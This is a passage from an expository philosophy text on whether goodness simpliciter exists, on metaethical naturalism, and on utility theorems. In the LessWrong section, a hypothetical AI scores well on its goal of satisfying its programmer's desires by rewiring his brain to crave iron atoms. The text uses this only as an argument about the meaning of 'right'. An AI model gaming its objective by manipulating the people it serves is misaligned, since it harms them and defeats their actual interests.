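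### Good in some respect

Thomson thought Geach's claim was slightly too strong, because what is good for Alfred need not be a good thing of any kind, so "good for Alfred" doesn't need a noun. Sven Danielsson has defended Geach's stricter claim. Thomson held that whatever is good is good in some respect. It may be good as a toaster, good with children, good for cats, or good to use in teaching logic. On this view, "Pleasure is good" might be short for "Pleasure is good for you", and "Beauty is good" for "Beauty is good to look at".

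This change lets Thomson answer an example that is a problem for Geach. Charles Pigden, in *Geach on 'Good'*, considers someone who thinks that a nuclear missile is simply evil, however efficient it is. He doesn't mean that it is a bad missile or a bad weapon, since it may be an excellent example of both. His "bad" doesn't seem to depend on any noun. Thomson can reply that he means the missile is bad for people.

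She has more trouble with cases where nobody benefits. Cosker-Rowland (2015), in *In defence of good simpliciter*, points out that some people think it would be good to punish a terrible wrongdoer even if this deterred or reformed nobody and had no other benefit. They may be wrong, but their opponents seem to understand them well enough to disagree. If "good" always meant good in some respect, it would be hard to say what they disagree about. Cosker-Rowland also gives everyday examples, such as the remark that it is good that the UK pardoned Alan Turing. Turing was long dead by then, and though the pardon may have comforted other people, the remark seems to mean more than that.

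The original argument also has a gap, which Thomson noticed. An adjective can depend on a noun in one use and stand alone in another. Someone can be a famous stamp collector, well known to other collectors, without being famous, but Muhammad Ali was simply famous. So the case of Frank shows only that "good" sometimes depends on a noun.

Thomson replied that we know what it is to be simply famous, namely to be well known, but nobody can tell us what it is to be simply good. Miles Tucker, in *Simply Good*, objects that this abandons her argument, because she was supposed to show from grammar that there is no such property and now uses the property's absence to settle the grammar. He seems to be right. Thomson's demand that we say in other words what goodness is also asks too much, since we can't easily do that for truth or existence either.

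### Torquemada's chess

Mahrad Almotahari and Adam Hosein (2014), in *Is anything just plain good?*, try to close the gap without assuming that "good" always depends on a noun. Their argument has four premises:

1. If goodness simpliciter exists, we can think about it.
2. If we can think about it, we can express it by using "good" on its own, as in "Pleasure is good".
3. If "good" can express it there, "good" can also express it before a noun, as in "Pleasure is a good sensation".
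4. But "good" never expresses it before a noun.

It follows that there is no such property.

The third premise is the new one, and they support it with the example of "famous". Suppose Roger Federer plays a little chess, and someone points at him and says, "That guy is a famous chess player." Her friend, who has never heard of Federer, will think he is famous for chess. The speaker can add that he isn't, and her first statement is still true, because Federer is famous and he plays chess. So "famous" can still have its plain use in front of a noun.

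Almotahari and Hosein try the same thing with "good" for the fourth premise. Tomás de Torquemada, the Spanish Grand Inquisitor, was a good professional torturer. Suppose he was also a chess player. It doesn't follow that he was a good chess player, and calling him one while adding "of course, he wasn't good as a chess player" is a contradiction. Pain is a good source of creativity, and pain is a sensation, but it doesn't follow that pain is a good sensation. Having a headache is a good excuse to leave a party, and it is a state of affairs, but it doesn't follow that it is a good state of affairs. Almotahari and Hosein could find no reading on which these inferences are valid, and neither could the people they asked.

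Thomas Byrne (2016), in *Might anything be plain good?*, thinks Almotahari and Hosein chose their examples badly. Hardly anyone believes that torturers or pains are simply good, so we would not hear "good" that way even if it had that meaning. He suggests imagining someone who says "Love is a good source of creativity" to a person who claims that all sources of creativity are immoral. Here "good" seems to describe love itself. But Almotahari and Hosein have an answer to cases like this. During a conversation about cheating in sport, "Federer is a good tennis player" might mean that he is an honest man who plays tennis. The conversation has supplied the respect in which he is good, namely moral character, and the remark about love may work in the same way.

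Byrne mainly objects to the third premise, and his counterexample is "flat". A flat road is flat for a road. A road with no bumps larger than a millimetre would be very flat for a road, but a snooker table with the same surface would not be flat for a snooker table. So "flat" before a noun behaves like "big". But we can also say that a surface is simply flat, meaning that it has no bumps at all. An adjective can therefore depend on the noun whenever it comes before one and still have a meaning that doesn't depend on any noun.

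This refutes the third premise as a general rule. Almotahari and Hosein could make an exception for words like "flat", "empty" and "straight", whose scales end at no bumps, no contents or no bends. Byrne concedes that "good" is not such a word, but he thinks the exception would be ad hoc. The exception seems less arbitrary than that, because plain "flat" gets its meaning from the end of its scale, and "good" has nothing comparable. So Byrne has shown that the argument fails as it stands, but not that "good" has a plain meaning.

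### Inventing a word

Richard Arneson suggested that even if English had no way to say that something is simply good, the property might still exist, and philosophers could invent a word for it, such as "good*". He compared Moore to Einstein, who also needed new concepts to state his theories.

Almotahari and Hosein reply that consequentialists usually say ordinary people notice goodness all the time and act on it, so it would be strange if nobody had ever found a word for it. Goodness is supposed to differ in this way from the Higgs boson, which nobody could have named before particle physics. This is a good answer to Moore, who thought everyone has the property in mind when asking whether something is good, but a weaker one to someone who thinks the goodness of outcomes is a theoretical quantity that we have to work out from many facts about how people's lives go.

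An invented word also needs a meaning. A philosopher who says that "good*" means "good, full stop" has explained nothing to Geach, who asked why we should assume that a special philosophical use of a word means anything at all. Tucker does better. He says that people who introduce a basic term without defining it should at least state the principles that govern it, and he finds three in Moore:

- Whether a thing is intrinsically good depends only on what it is like in itself.
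- It would still be intrinsically good if nothing else existed.
- An act is right only if no alternative would have had intrinsically better results.

These principles tell us how to use the word, but they don't guarantee that anything fits them.

Tucker also thinks Thomson misread Moore. According to Thomson, Moore believed that a good toaster is a toaster that also has the property of goodness, and that everything good in any respect has this property. Tucker shows that this view leads to absurdity. If something were good in no respect, it would be a good counterexample to the claim that everything is good, and so good in some respect. On this view, everything would therefore be good, and by similar reasoning everything would be bad.

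But Moore wrote in a later preface to his book that the property he cared about was only one of those that "good" commonly stands for, so he did not have to claim that good toasters and good burglars have it. This avoids the absurdity but does not answer Geach's charge. As Tucker accepts, something intrinsically good in Moore's sense is still good full stop, rather than good for someone or good of its kind.

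### Good states of affairs

Perhaps consequentialists can do without goodness simpliciter. Fergus Peace (2017) thinks, in *Who needs 'just plain' goodness*, that moral philosophers should give it up and study the property of being a good state of affairs. The phrase "good state of affairs" has the form Geach required, an adjective with a noun. Geach used a similar phrase in a footnote to *Good and Evil*, where he says we should expect "a good world" from a good Creator.

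Almotahari and Hosein doubt that the noun in "good state of affairs" adds anything. A famous imam is famous as an imam, but a famous object is just something famous, since nothing is famous as an object. They find it equally hard to see how something could be good as a state of affairs. Similarly, 57 miles an hour may be a good speed for getting home on time or avoiding a fine, but it isn't good simply as a speed. If they are right, a "good state of affairs" is either a state of affairs that is simply good, or one that is good by a standard the noun doesn't provide.

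A consequentialist might answer that she doesn't need "good", because she only has to say which outcome is *better*. Almotahari and Hosein assume that one world can be better than another only if worlds can be good. The word "big" suggests otherwise. Nothing is simply big, but an elephant is bigger than a flea, and we don't have to ask "bigger as what?"

"Big" and "tall" stop depending on the noun they modify when we turn them into comparisons, but "good" doesn't. If Frank is a taller burglar than Joe, and both are parents, then Frank is also a taller parent than Joe. But if Frank is a better burglar than Joe, it doesn't follow that he is a better parent. So Geach's comparison of "good" with "big" understates his case.

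She could say instead that one outcome is better *for people* than another, and add up the benefits and harms to each person. Almotahari and Hosein accept for the sake of argument that this makes sense, but they think it would make consequentialism much less compelling. If you and four others were starving on a boat, and the others would survive only if you died and they ate you, there would be nothing odd about saying that you don't have to die, even if your death would be better for the group. But many people do find it odd to say that you don't have to do what would simply be better.

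Utilitarians can also leave out the word "good" and say that we should produce as much pleasure as possible. Almotahari and Hosein accept that this is still a kind of consequentialism. So even if Geach's argument succeeds, it can't refute utilitarianism. But Moore wrote in 1903 that being morally bound to do something just means that it would produce the most good. A utilitarian who speaks only of pleasure can't claim that her theory is true by definition in this way, and has to give us a reason to maximise pleasure.

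### Doubts that spread

Some complaints about goodness simpliciter apply equally to the rest of ethics. Cosker-Rowland argues that someone who rejects this property in particular needs a reason that doesn't also count against other ethical properties. For example, Thomson observed that outside philosophy it would be strange to announce that pleasure is good. But it would be just as strange to point at a child in a playground and announce that it would be wrong to kill her. Both remarks sound odd because they are so obvious, and the oddness of the second doesn't make us doubt that killing her would be wrong.

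Thomson also says that once we know what a toaster or a tennis player is, we can work out what makes a good one, but that we have no such standard for what is simply good. Cosker-Rowland replies that people disagree as much about what makes someone a good person as about what is simply good, yet Thomson doesn't conclude that there are no good people.

This is a fair demand to make of Thomson, who wants to keep the rest of ethics. It doesn't trouble an error theorist, who is happy to extend the doubts to the rest of ethics too. Pigden, an error theorist, defends Moore's use of "good" as meaningful but thinks that nothing has the property it stands for.

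### Kraut's double counting

Richard Kraut's *Against Absolute Goodness* (2011) offers a reason to reject absolute goodness that doesn't generalize. Kraut is willing to grant that talk of absolute goodness, or goodness simpliciter, makes sense, but he thinks that nothing has the property. Suppose you are deciding whether to go on a holiday you would enjoy. The pleasure would be good for you, which is a reason to go. If pleasure is also absolutely good, you should have a second reason. But nobody who had already counted the pleasure as good for her would count it again as absolutely good. Kraut thinks the best explanation is that absolute goodness never gives us reasons, and that the best explanation for this is that nothing is absolutely good.

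Cosker-Rowland has another explanation. Derek Parfit remarked that it would be odd to claim three reasons for taking a medicine: that it is the safest, the most effective and the best. It is the best because it is safe and effective, so being the best is not a further reason to take it. Similarly, the pleasure is your reason for going on holiday, and the facts that it is good for you and good simpliciter have force as reasons only because of the pleasure. Some philosophers base a general account of value on this idea.

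This deals with the double counting, but it gives us no reason to believe in goodness simpliciter, since we could explain your decision equally well without it. Better evidence would come from cases where something seems worth wanting even though it is good for nobody, or for nobody we care about. Cosker-Rowland imagines a rainforest whose survival would benefit only one evil person, and thinks we would still have reason to hope it survives. This example requires us to ignore the animals living there. Cosker-Rowland's example of Wittgenstein avoids that problem. Suppose doing philosophy made his life worse and his work never did anyone else any good. We might still be glad he did it, because his work was so insightful.

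Kraut can say that we have no reason to be glad, or that we are secretly thinking of his readers. People who disagree about this disagree about what is worth caring about, and studying the grammar of adjectives won't settle that.

### "Heavy" and "haunted"

Examples from outside ethics show that Geach's test can't settle whether an adjective describes something real. "Heavy" is attributive, because a heavy kitten is not a heavy animal. But the kitten has a definite weight, whatever we compare it with, so an attributive adjective can describe a real quantity. "Haunted" is predicative, because a haunted house that is also a hotel is a haunted hotel, but no house is haunted unless there are ghosts.

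So a word can fail the test even though it corresponds to a real quantity, and pass even though nothing has the property it names. Almotahari and Hosein therefore need their first two premises to connect what exists with what we can think and say. Those premises are plausible if we are all familiar with goodness, but not if we have to discover it.

The test is better at exposing bad arguments. Someone may infer from our calling knives, friends and outcomes "good" that they share a property, which outcomes have in different amounts. The Frank example shows that this doesn't follow. Someone who believes that outcomes have such a property needs other evidence for it, like the evidence we get of the kitten's weight by putting the kitten on the kitchen scales.

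## Whether worth could be identical to a natural property

If outcomes or lives have moral worth, it may be a property we already know under another name. People drank water for thousands of years before anyone knew that it was H₂O. Naturalists think that worth could likewise turn out to be happiness, or whatever people would want if they knew enough, or some more complicated natural property. Moore's open-question argument is the best-known attempt to show that worth cannot be identical to any natural property.

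### The open question

Moore's argument of 1903 applies to any natural property, but it is easiest to follow with pleasure:

1. If "good" meant "pleasant", then "This is pleasant, but is it good?" would be as pointless a question as "This is pleasant, but is it pleasant?"
2. It isn't pointless. Someone who has just enjoyed a cruel joke might seriously ask it.
3. So "good" doesn't mean "pleasant", and we can show in the same way that it doesn't mean the same as any other description in natural terms.
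4. If two words differ in meaning, they stand for different properties.
5. So goodness is not a natural property.

Andrew Reisner recounts in *Metaethics for Everyone* that Moore's argument helped convince a generation of philosophers that there were no moral properties at all, although Moore himself had argued for a special kind of moral property. In 1936 A. J. Ayer agreed with Moore that "good" stands for no natural property, but he also thought that a statement describes something only if experience could verify it. He concluded that "good" describes nothing, and that calling a thing good only expresses approval of it.

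Step 1 is doubtful when the proposed definition is complicated. Someone who understands arithmetic can seriously wonder whether 17 times 23 is 391, even though the answer follows from what the numerals and "times" mean. Similarly, we might wonder whether a complicated definition of "good" is correct even if it is.

Most naturalists today accept that "good" differs in meaning from any natural description, and reject step 4 instead. The chemist John Dalton knew what "water" meant, but he thought that a particle of water contained one hydrogen atom, when it contains two. "This is water, but is it H₂O?" was an open question for him, and he would have answered it wrongly. "Water" and "H₂O" differ in meaning but refer to the same stuff. In Kirchin's *Reading Parfit* (2017), a collection of essays on Derek Parfit with Parfit's replies, David Copp points out that someone can believe there is water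 in Donner Lake without believing there is H₂O in it, because she has two concepts of the same liquid.

This reply shows only that goodness could be a natural property. Chemists after Dalton had evidence about water, and they also knew what they were looking for, because everyone used "water" for the stuff in rivers and rain, whatever it turned out to be. A naturalist about ethics needs a similar account of what connects "good" to a particular property.

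### Railton's well-informed adviser

Railton made a detailed proposal in 1986. He started with what is good for a person, and identified it with what that person would want their actual self to want if they were fully informed and made no mistakes in reasoning. In his example, a traveller called Lonnie feels miserable and craves milk, not realising that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him feel worse. Lonnie-Plus, who knows everything about Lonnie's body and circumstances, would want him to drink clear fluids instead. So clear fluids are good for Lonnie, whatever he currently thinks.

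Lonnie-Plus has to be an adviser because what he would want for himself is not a reliable guide to what is good for Lonnie. For example, he knows the way to every pharmacy in the city, so he does not need a map, but he would want Lonnie to have one.

Railton's reduction does some of what we expect from the reduction of heat. Facts about Lonnie's body determine what Lonnie-Plus would want, and a doctor can discover those facts without any opinion about what is good. It also helps explain how people learn. If Lonnie feels unwell, happens to drink water and feels better, he is likely to want water the next time he feels unwell, so over time his desires move closer to his good.

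According to Railton, the morally right arrangement is roughly the one that fully informed people would approve if they counted everyone's interests equally. A mother who thinks her own children come first will want to know why she should do the same. Railton answers that societies which ignore a group's interests tend to suffer unrest, and that this pressure helps explain why moral codes have come to include more people. This is an empirical claim, so it doesn't rely on a moral idea such as fairness to reduce morality. But it works best for groups that can cause unrest. Cattle can't organize against us, so if they have moral status, it isn't because of any pressure they put on us.

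*Parfit's Ethics* (Chappell 2021) sets out Parfit's more basic objection to views that derive reasons from desires. Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain except when it will happen on a Tuesday. This man would choose an agonising operation next Tuesday over a much milder one on Wednesday. He knows exactly how the operation will feel and that he will regret his choice, so more information wouldn't change his mind. If his informed self shares the attitude, Railton's account seems to imply that the agonising operation is better for him.

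David Sobel defends such views by arguing that if someone will later have a reason to get something, he already has a reason to help bring it about. On Tuesday the man will desperately want the pain to stop, so he has a reason now to choose Wednesday. Chappell answers that this gives the desire to escape agony no more weight than any other equally strong desire, such as a desire to count blades of grass. Even if nobody is like the man in the example, the example is still relevant, because an identity has to hold in imaginary cases as well as real ones. If water is H₂O, then no possible liquid without hydrogen is water. So Railton must either accept the verdict about the operation or explain why it seems so wrong to us.

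Theories like Railton's also have a problem if two people can know everything and still want different things for the world. Michael Smith, whose theory of desirability resembles Railton's, dealt with this in 1994 by saying that something is desirable only if everyone free of ignorance and other faults in their reasoning would come to desire it. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024), Smith thinks his earlier approach is a dead end and looks for the answer in what it is to be an agent.

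### Jackson and the triangles

In the 1990s, Frank Jackson proposed a reduction that starts from ordinary moral beliefs and does not require guessing in advance which natural property goodness is. He collects the platitudes about morality that people would still accept after thinking them through. These might include that killing is usually wrong, that a fair judge treats like cases alike, and that people generally have a reason to do what is right. Each moral word occurs in many of these platitudes, which links them into a network.

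Jackson then treats the network as a description of unknown properties. If we write all the platitudes as one long sentence M(right, fair, good, …), we can replace the moral words with blanks to get M(x₁, x₂, x₃, …). Rightness is whatever property fills the first blank when all the blanks are filled in correctly. We could identify people in the same way. Suppose we know that one person in an office starts all the rumours and that this person's boss always believes them. We don't know either name, but with enough facts about the staff we could work out both.

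Jackson thinks that only natural properties can fill the blanks. Reisner gives a simplified argument inspired by Jackson's. Its first premise is that two situations can't differ morally without differing in some natural way. Each good event in a possible world, with its circumstances, can be described completely in natural terms. Joining these descriptions with "or" produces a very long natural description that fits all the good events in that world and nothing else. Joining the long descriptions for every possible world produces one that nobody could write down, but it stands for a natural property that belongs, in every possible world, to exactly the things that are good. If properties that necessarily belong to the same things are one property, then goodness is that natural property.

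Triangles are a good test of this last step. On a flat surface, a triangle must have three equal angles if it has three equal sides, and vice versa. But we check the sides with a ruler and the angles with a protractor, and having equal sides seems to be a different property from having equal angles. Among four-sided figures, a rhombus can have equal sides without equal angles, and a rectangle can have equal angles without equal sides. Parfit uses a similar example from arithmetic. The number 2 is the only even prime and the only positive square root of 4, but being an even prime is not the same as being the positive square root of 4.

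Jackson would say that being equal-sided and being equal-angled are a single property of triangles, described in two ways. This view is hard to refute because people can decide how finely to count properties. Parfit thinks we can use "property" in both ways, counting the arithmetical properties as one for some purposes and as two for others. But then Jackson's conclusion depends on which way we choose. Someone who counts more finely can accept his whole construction and still hold that goodness is a further property, which things have whenever they fit the long natural description.

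Even if we count properties as Jackson does, the long description explains worth poorly. Physicists found a pattern in hot things that someone could recognise without a thermometer, but we have to know which events are good before we can list them, and the finished list needn't show what they have in common. The list can't persuade an error theorist either, because she thinks there are no good events to put on it. Reisner seems right to conclude that believing in moral properties of this kind commits us to so little that it doesn't help us work out which moral claims are true.

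### Moral Twin Earth

Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons attacked naturalism by asking what connects moral words to natural properties. They adapted a thought experiment by Hilary Putnam, in which a distant planet has a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical make-up, XYZ. The inhabitants call it "water". If a visitor from Earth says "Water is H₂O" and an inhabitant says "Water is not H₂O", they don't disagree, because they are talking about different liquids.

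Their target was Richard Boyd, who thought that a moral word refers to whatever natural property causally regulates our use of it, much as the stuff in rivers regulates our use of "water". *Moral Twin Earth* (2011), a post on the blog Philosophy, et cetera, presents the argument with happiness as the example. With some details from Horgan and Timmons's own version, it goes like this:

1. Suppose that Boyd is right, and that on Earth the property regulating our use of "right" is that of maximising happiness.
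2. On Moral Twin Earth people also use "right" to praise acts and to decide what to do. But they feel guilt more readily than we do, and sympathy less, and what regulates their use of the word is whether an act conforms to certain strict rules.
3. Then "right" refers to one property when we use it and to another when they do.
4. A utilitarian from Earth says it would be right for the doctor in Transplant to kill her patient. A visitor from Moral Twin Earth says it would not be right. If step 3 is true, both can be speaking truly, and they no more disagree than the people talking about two liquids.
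5. But they obviously do disagree.
6. So Boyd is wrong about what "right" refers to.

The argument causes problems for a variety of naturalist views besides Boyd's, as Freiman (2014) notes in *Goodness and Moral Twin Earth*. Jackson's is an obvious candidate, since the people of Moral Twin Earth could have their own platitudes, and other properties might fill the blanks in them. According to *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth*, many philosophers think any version of naturalism that the objection applies to is hopeless.

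One way to resist the argument is to doubt step 5, which depends on our reaction to a very strange case. Jorn Sonderholm tried to debunk that reaction, and Horgan and Timmons have defended it in *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth*. David Merli's *Return to Moral Twin Earth* (2002) also argues that the case is less convincing once its details are filled in, but offers naturalists an answer even if the reaction is sound. They can be expressivists about the final "ought", the judgement with which a person stops deliberating and acts. If the utilitarian and the visitor both had to decide whether to operate on the patient, one would be for it and the other against. Their decisions would conflict even if their statements were compatible, just as two people who agree about the weather can disagree about whether to go to the beach.

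This is probably the naturalists' best answer, because it assumes so little. But it means that the two speakers disagree about what to do, not about whether the act has the property that "right" was supposed to name. A naturalist who wants to say that the speaker on one planet is simply mistaken has to hold that "right" refers to the same property on both planets.

She could borrow David Lewis's idea that some properties are so basic to the world that words refer to them even when people use those words only roughly correctly. If one tribe regularly called pyrite "gold" and another didn't, both could still be talking about the element, and the first tribe would be making mistakes. Smith is tempted to apply this idea to morality but doesn't commit himself to it. Applying it would require a reason to think that some moral property stands out from similar properties as clearly as gold stands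 out from other yellow things.

### Parfit's objections

Parfit thought that no form of naturalism could be true. He compared it to a confusion about heat, which "could not have turned out to be a cabbage". The concept of heat allowed for several answers about what heat is. By "heat" people meant, roughly, the property that melts ice and makes us feel warm, so chemists could discover which property that was. But they could rule out cabbages without any experiments. Parfit believed that anyone who understands what it is to have a reason, or to be wrong, can rule out natural properties in the same way.

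Parfit supported this by distinguishing a property that does something from the property of doing it. The Sun's brightness makes the Moon shine, but being bright is not the same as making the Moon shine. Similarly, maximising happiness might be what makes an act right. Utilitarians think so, and many of them are not naturalists. But according to Parfit, it wouldn't follow that maximising happiness is the same as being right. Heat is different, because molecular motion only had to be the property that has the effects of heat in order to be heat.

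Parfit also argued that such an identity would be trivial. Suppose that being right just is maximising happiness, and a utilitarian naturalist says that acts which maximise happiness are right. Her claim is supposed to be a great discovery about ethics, one that people could spend their lives disagreeing about. She seems to be saying that these acts have a further important property. But on her own view there is no further property, so she has told us only that acts which maximise happiness maximise happiness.

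Naturalists can reply that "water is H₂O" is not trivial, even though it mentions only one substance. Parfit anticipated this reply, and thought that scientific identities are informative because they relate one property to others. When physicists identified heat with molecular motion, for example, they told us that molecular motion melts ice and warms our hands. A naturalist who identifies rightness with a natural property therefore needs to show that this identity also relates one property to others.

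Copp uses utilitarianism only as an illustration and doesn't accept it. His own theory identifies wrongness with a different natural property. In his view, people have to live in societies to get most of what they need and value, but conflicts constantly threaten their cooperation. A moral code that most people accept can reduce this problem, and some codes would reduce it more than others. Copp holds that wrongness is, roughly, the property of being forbidden by the code that would reduce it most. Whether or not this is true, it isn't trivial, because it explains how wrongness is related to the rest of human life. We can still ask whether we ought to obey that code, but Copp expects this, because he agrees that no natural description means the same as "wrong".

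Copp also denies that he needs to explain away the difference between natural properties and normative ones, which concern how people should act or what they have reason to do. If wrongness is a normative property, and it is identical to some natural property, then that natural property is normative too. Non-naturalists say that no natural property could be normative, but most of them also say that normativity is unanalysable, so it is hard to see how they could explain why. Copp has a point, though we can know that two things are different without being able to define either, as we do with heat and cabbages. The main weakness of Parfit's comparison is that a sense of obvious difference isn't reliable. Chemists who believed in caloric were sure that they understood heat, and would have said that it was nothing like motion.

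Parfit went further and called naturalism "close to nihilism". He argued that if we could state every fact in natural terms, we would have no reason to keep moral words, because there would be no facts that only they could state. Copp replies that we would lose a great deal without them. Even if wrongness were the same property as undermining general welfare, someone could believe that torture undermines general welfare without believing that torture is wrong. Without the word "wrong" or an equivalent, she couldn't form the belief that torture is wrong, and nobody could ask whether the two properties are the same.

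Copp distinguishes two meanings of "fact", a state of affairs in the world and a true proposition. "There is water in the lake" and "There is H₂O in the lake" describe one state of affairs but are two true propositions. Copp thinks the same goes for "Torture is wrong" and its equivalent in natural terms, so he can say that moral facts are natural when "fact" means a state of affairs but not when it means a true proposition.

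Parfit was delighted by this. He wrote that Copp believes in normative facts that are not natural, and that he and Copp had resolved what used to be their main disagreement about metaethics. By then Parfit thought that moral truths, like those of arithmetic, don't require strange objects or properties in the world. But he and Copp may have agreed on less than he thought. Nobody thinks that a chemist who describes a lake as full of H₂O has left out the fact that it is full of water. If moral facts are additional only in that way, a naturalist has given up very little. Parfit and Copp seem to have agreed about propositions, whereas Moore's claim was about properties.

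### The same dispute on LessWrong

Several writers on the forum LessWrong have argued about reduction in much the same way, though not always in the philosophers' terms. In *Morality as Fixed Computation* (2008), Yudkowsky responds to the philosopher Toby Ord, who had suggested that when Yudkowsky says "I should do X", he means that he would try to do X if he were fully informed. Yudkowsky rejects this reading, which is close to Railton's view.

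His reason is that people's wants can change without changing what is right. He imagines an artificial intelligence whose goal is to satisfy its programmer's desires, with strong desires counting for more than weak ones. The easiest way to get a high score would be to alter the programmer's brain so that he craved something plentiful, such as iron atoms, and then supply them. If "right" meant "whatever people want", it would be right to do this.

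Yudkowsky compares two calculators. When someone enters 2 + 3, the first works out the sum of 2 and 3. The second works out what it will itself display, so anything it displays is correct. He thinks we are like the first calculator, and that "right" refers to the answer to a fixed question. That question includes how to save people from harm, how we can all have more fun, and many other concerns. Nobody can write the whole question down, but a pill that made us love murder would not make murder right, because the question would stay the same.

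In the comments, Ord asks how we can tell which question belongs to which person. Suppose Mary cares only about her own pleasure, but certain arguments would lead her to care about everyone's. Yudkowsky answers that her question already includes how she would respond to those arguments, so what she "should" do may well be to maximise everyone's pleasure. This brings him back towards Ord's summary. He must also separate changes that improve a person's view, such as learning a fact, from changes that corrupt it, such as taking a drug. He admits that this is itself a moral judgement, and that the process has to start from an uncorrected standard because a definition can't depend on its own result. But if he has to choose that standard by deciding which influences on Mary are good, his reduction uses some of the morality it was meant to explain.

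Other readers accused Yudkowsky of relativism, since people with different brains might have different questions in mind when they ask what is right. This is the problem of Moral Twin Earth. He thinks the ancient Greeks and modern people share a frame of reference that a machine built only to make paperclips lacks. Such a machine wouldn't be wrong about what is right, because its question would be different. That is easier to accept about the machine than about the people of Moral Twin Earth, who praise and blame each other as we do.

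Luke Muehlhauser's *Pluralistic Moral Reductionism* (2011) treats many moral disputes as disputes about words. Whether a falling tree makes a sound when nobody hears it depends on whether "sound" means vibrations in the air or an experience in someone's mind. Once we separate these meanings, there is nothing left to argue about. Muehlhauser suggests doing the same with "right" and "good". If someone asks whether capitalism is the best economic system, we should ask what she means by "best" and then look at the evidence.

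He accordingly answers Moore that if a speaker has announced that by "good" she means "tending to increase well-being", it is out of place to ask her whether increasing well-being is good. This avoids Moore's question without answering it. People accept that there are two kinds of sound, but if a utilitarian and a Kantian each announced a definition of "right", they would still have to decide whether to lie to the murderer at the door, and each would think the other had decided wrongly. A believer in caloric likewise could not have saved his theory by announcing that "heat" meant caloric.

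Muehlhauser himself suspects that no definition a person announces ever matches what she really means by "ought", and he calls every such definition a fake utility function. So he also replies to Moore, crediting Yudkowsky, that the true definition of "good" is so long and complicated that any short one will leave us unsatisfied. The arithmetic example shows why this could be correct, but we can't check it until someone produces the long definition. Muehlhauser hopes that a better understanding of the brain will eventually reveal what people mean when they ask what is right.

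In *A Defense of Naive Metaethics* (2011), Will Sawin argues that "should" has a meaning that no description of the physical world captures. Muehlhauser had said that a claim about what ought to be is about either what is or what is not, and that he soon loses interest in what is not. Sawin replies that Muehlhauser is presumably very interested in what to do with the options he has. Someone could know every physical fact about two job offers, including how each would make her feel, and still have to ask which to take.

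This is Moore's question as it occurs to a person making a decision, and it is a good reply to anyone who thinks definitions can settle moral disputes. But Sawin says only that these claims don't reduce "by definition", and Copp and Railton agree. They think natural descriptions and moral words differ in meaning but could stand for the same property, so Sawin would need a further argument against them.

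Another LessWrong post, *What is/are the definition(s) of "Should"?*, helps to explain why these writers disagree. It distinguishes two ways of defining "should", by the process that produces our judgements about what we should do and by the process that uses those judgements to make decisions. Yudkowsky's fixed question belongs to the first process, while Sawin is concerned with the second. The people of Moral Twin Earth use "right" just as we do but reach their judgements differently, so it isn't surprising that we find it hard to say whether they mean the same thing by it.

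### What each side has to show

A naturalist who identifies worth with a particular property has to pick out that property without making moral judgements. She also has to explain what connects moral words to it, and why people who seem to disagree about morality usually do. The property itself has to explain something, as molecular motion explains why ice melts. Railton comes closest to meeting these demands when he discusses what is good for one person, Lonnie. He is less convincing about why everyone's good should count equally.

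Non-naturalists have to show that worth and its natural counterpart are two properties, not one property under two concepts. An open question can't show this, as Dalton's mistake about water shows. The best evidence would be a case where something has one property without the other. Non-naturalists can produce such cases against simple proposals. For example, a contented life in bed on a happiness pill has plenty of pleasure but seems to have little worth. They can't produce one against Jackson's enormous description, because nearly all of them agree that worth can't vary unless something natural varies too. So they need another argument, perhaps that a thing's natural features explain its worth and that nothing explains itself. They must also explain why worth, if it is a separate property, always follows the natural facts. Horgan and Timmons (1992), in *Troubles on moral twin earth*, insist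 that such a connection needs an explanation.

Neither side can easily settle the argument without saying what makes a property normative. Stephen Finlay observes in *Defining Normativity* that it is hard to find a definition everyone in the field accepts. Without a shared definition, a naturalist may claim to have found a normative property in nature, and her opponent may reply that he meant something else by "normative".

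Even if the naturalists are right, their view does not by itself provide a scale of worth. Lonnie-Plus ranks only Lonnie's options. To count everyone's interests equally, Railton must also compare Lonnie's gains with other people's.

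## What the theorems about utility prove about goodness

Lonnie-Plus can rank Lonnie's drinks, but a ranking doesn't show how much better one drink is than another. Decision theorists can turn some rankings into scales if they cover gambles as well as guaranteed outcomes. Harsanyi also used gambles to combine different people's scales into a total. Both results are theorems, so their conclusions follow from their premises, but people dispute whether those conclusions are about goodness.

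### From a ranking to numbers

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms concern preferences among prospects. A prospect is a set of possible outcomes with their probabilities, such as a 30 per cent chance of rain and a 70 per cent chance of sun. There are several versions of the axioms, and Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, give one with four:

1. Completeness: given any two prospects, a person prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
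2. Transitivity: if she likes a first prospect at least as much as a second, and the second at least as much as a third, she likes the first at least as much as the third.
3. Independence: if she prefers one prospect to another, she still does after we mix the same chance of a third prospect into both.
4. Continuity: if she prefers a first prospect to a second and the second to a third, then some gamble between the first and the third is more attractive to her than the second, and some other gamble between them is less attractive.

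Anyone whose preferences obey these axioms has a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function.

Suppose Maya's favourite holiday is a trip to Iceland and her least favourite is staying at home. We can give Iceland a utility of 1 and home a utility of 0. We then ask her to consider a gamble in which she goes to Iceland if she wins and stays at home if she loses. What chance of winning would make the gamble exactly as attractive as a week by the sea? If she says 70 per cent, the week by the sea has a utility of 0.7.

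Suppose the same test gives camping a utility of 0.3. We can now work out how much Maya values a coin toss between the sea and camping. She values the sea as much as a 70 per cent chance of Iceland, and camping as much as a 30 per cent chance, so we can replace each with its equivalent. The coin toss then amounts to a 50 per cent chance of Iceland, and its utility is 0.5, the average of 0.7 and 0.3. As Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain, the rule of expected utility comes from such replacements and the ordinary laws of probability.

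We could have chosen numbers other than 0 and 1. If we multiply every number by 10 and add 3, Iceland gets 13, home gets 3 and the sea gets 10. The 70 per cent gamble then has an expected utility of 0.7 × 13 + 0.3 × 3 = 10, which is still equal to the sea's. But if we square the original numbers, the sea gets 0.49 while the gamble stays at 0.7, so the rule wrongly implies that Maya prefers the gamble.

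Squaring the numbers keeps her holidays in the right order, and we could use the squares if we took their square roots before averaging. So the original numbers are special only to someone who wants to average them directly. John Weymark made this point in 1991 in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism*.

The number 0.7 therefore describes which gambles Maya would accept, and it need not measure anything that existed before we asked her. Statisticians similarly choose chess ratings so that the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often each will win. Adding 100 to everyone's rating would not change those predictions. The theorem holds whether Maya has in mind some expected quantity of enjoyment that explains her answer or just has a feel for which risks are worth taking.

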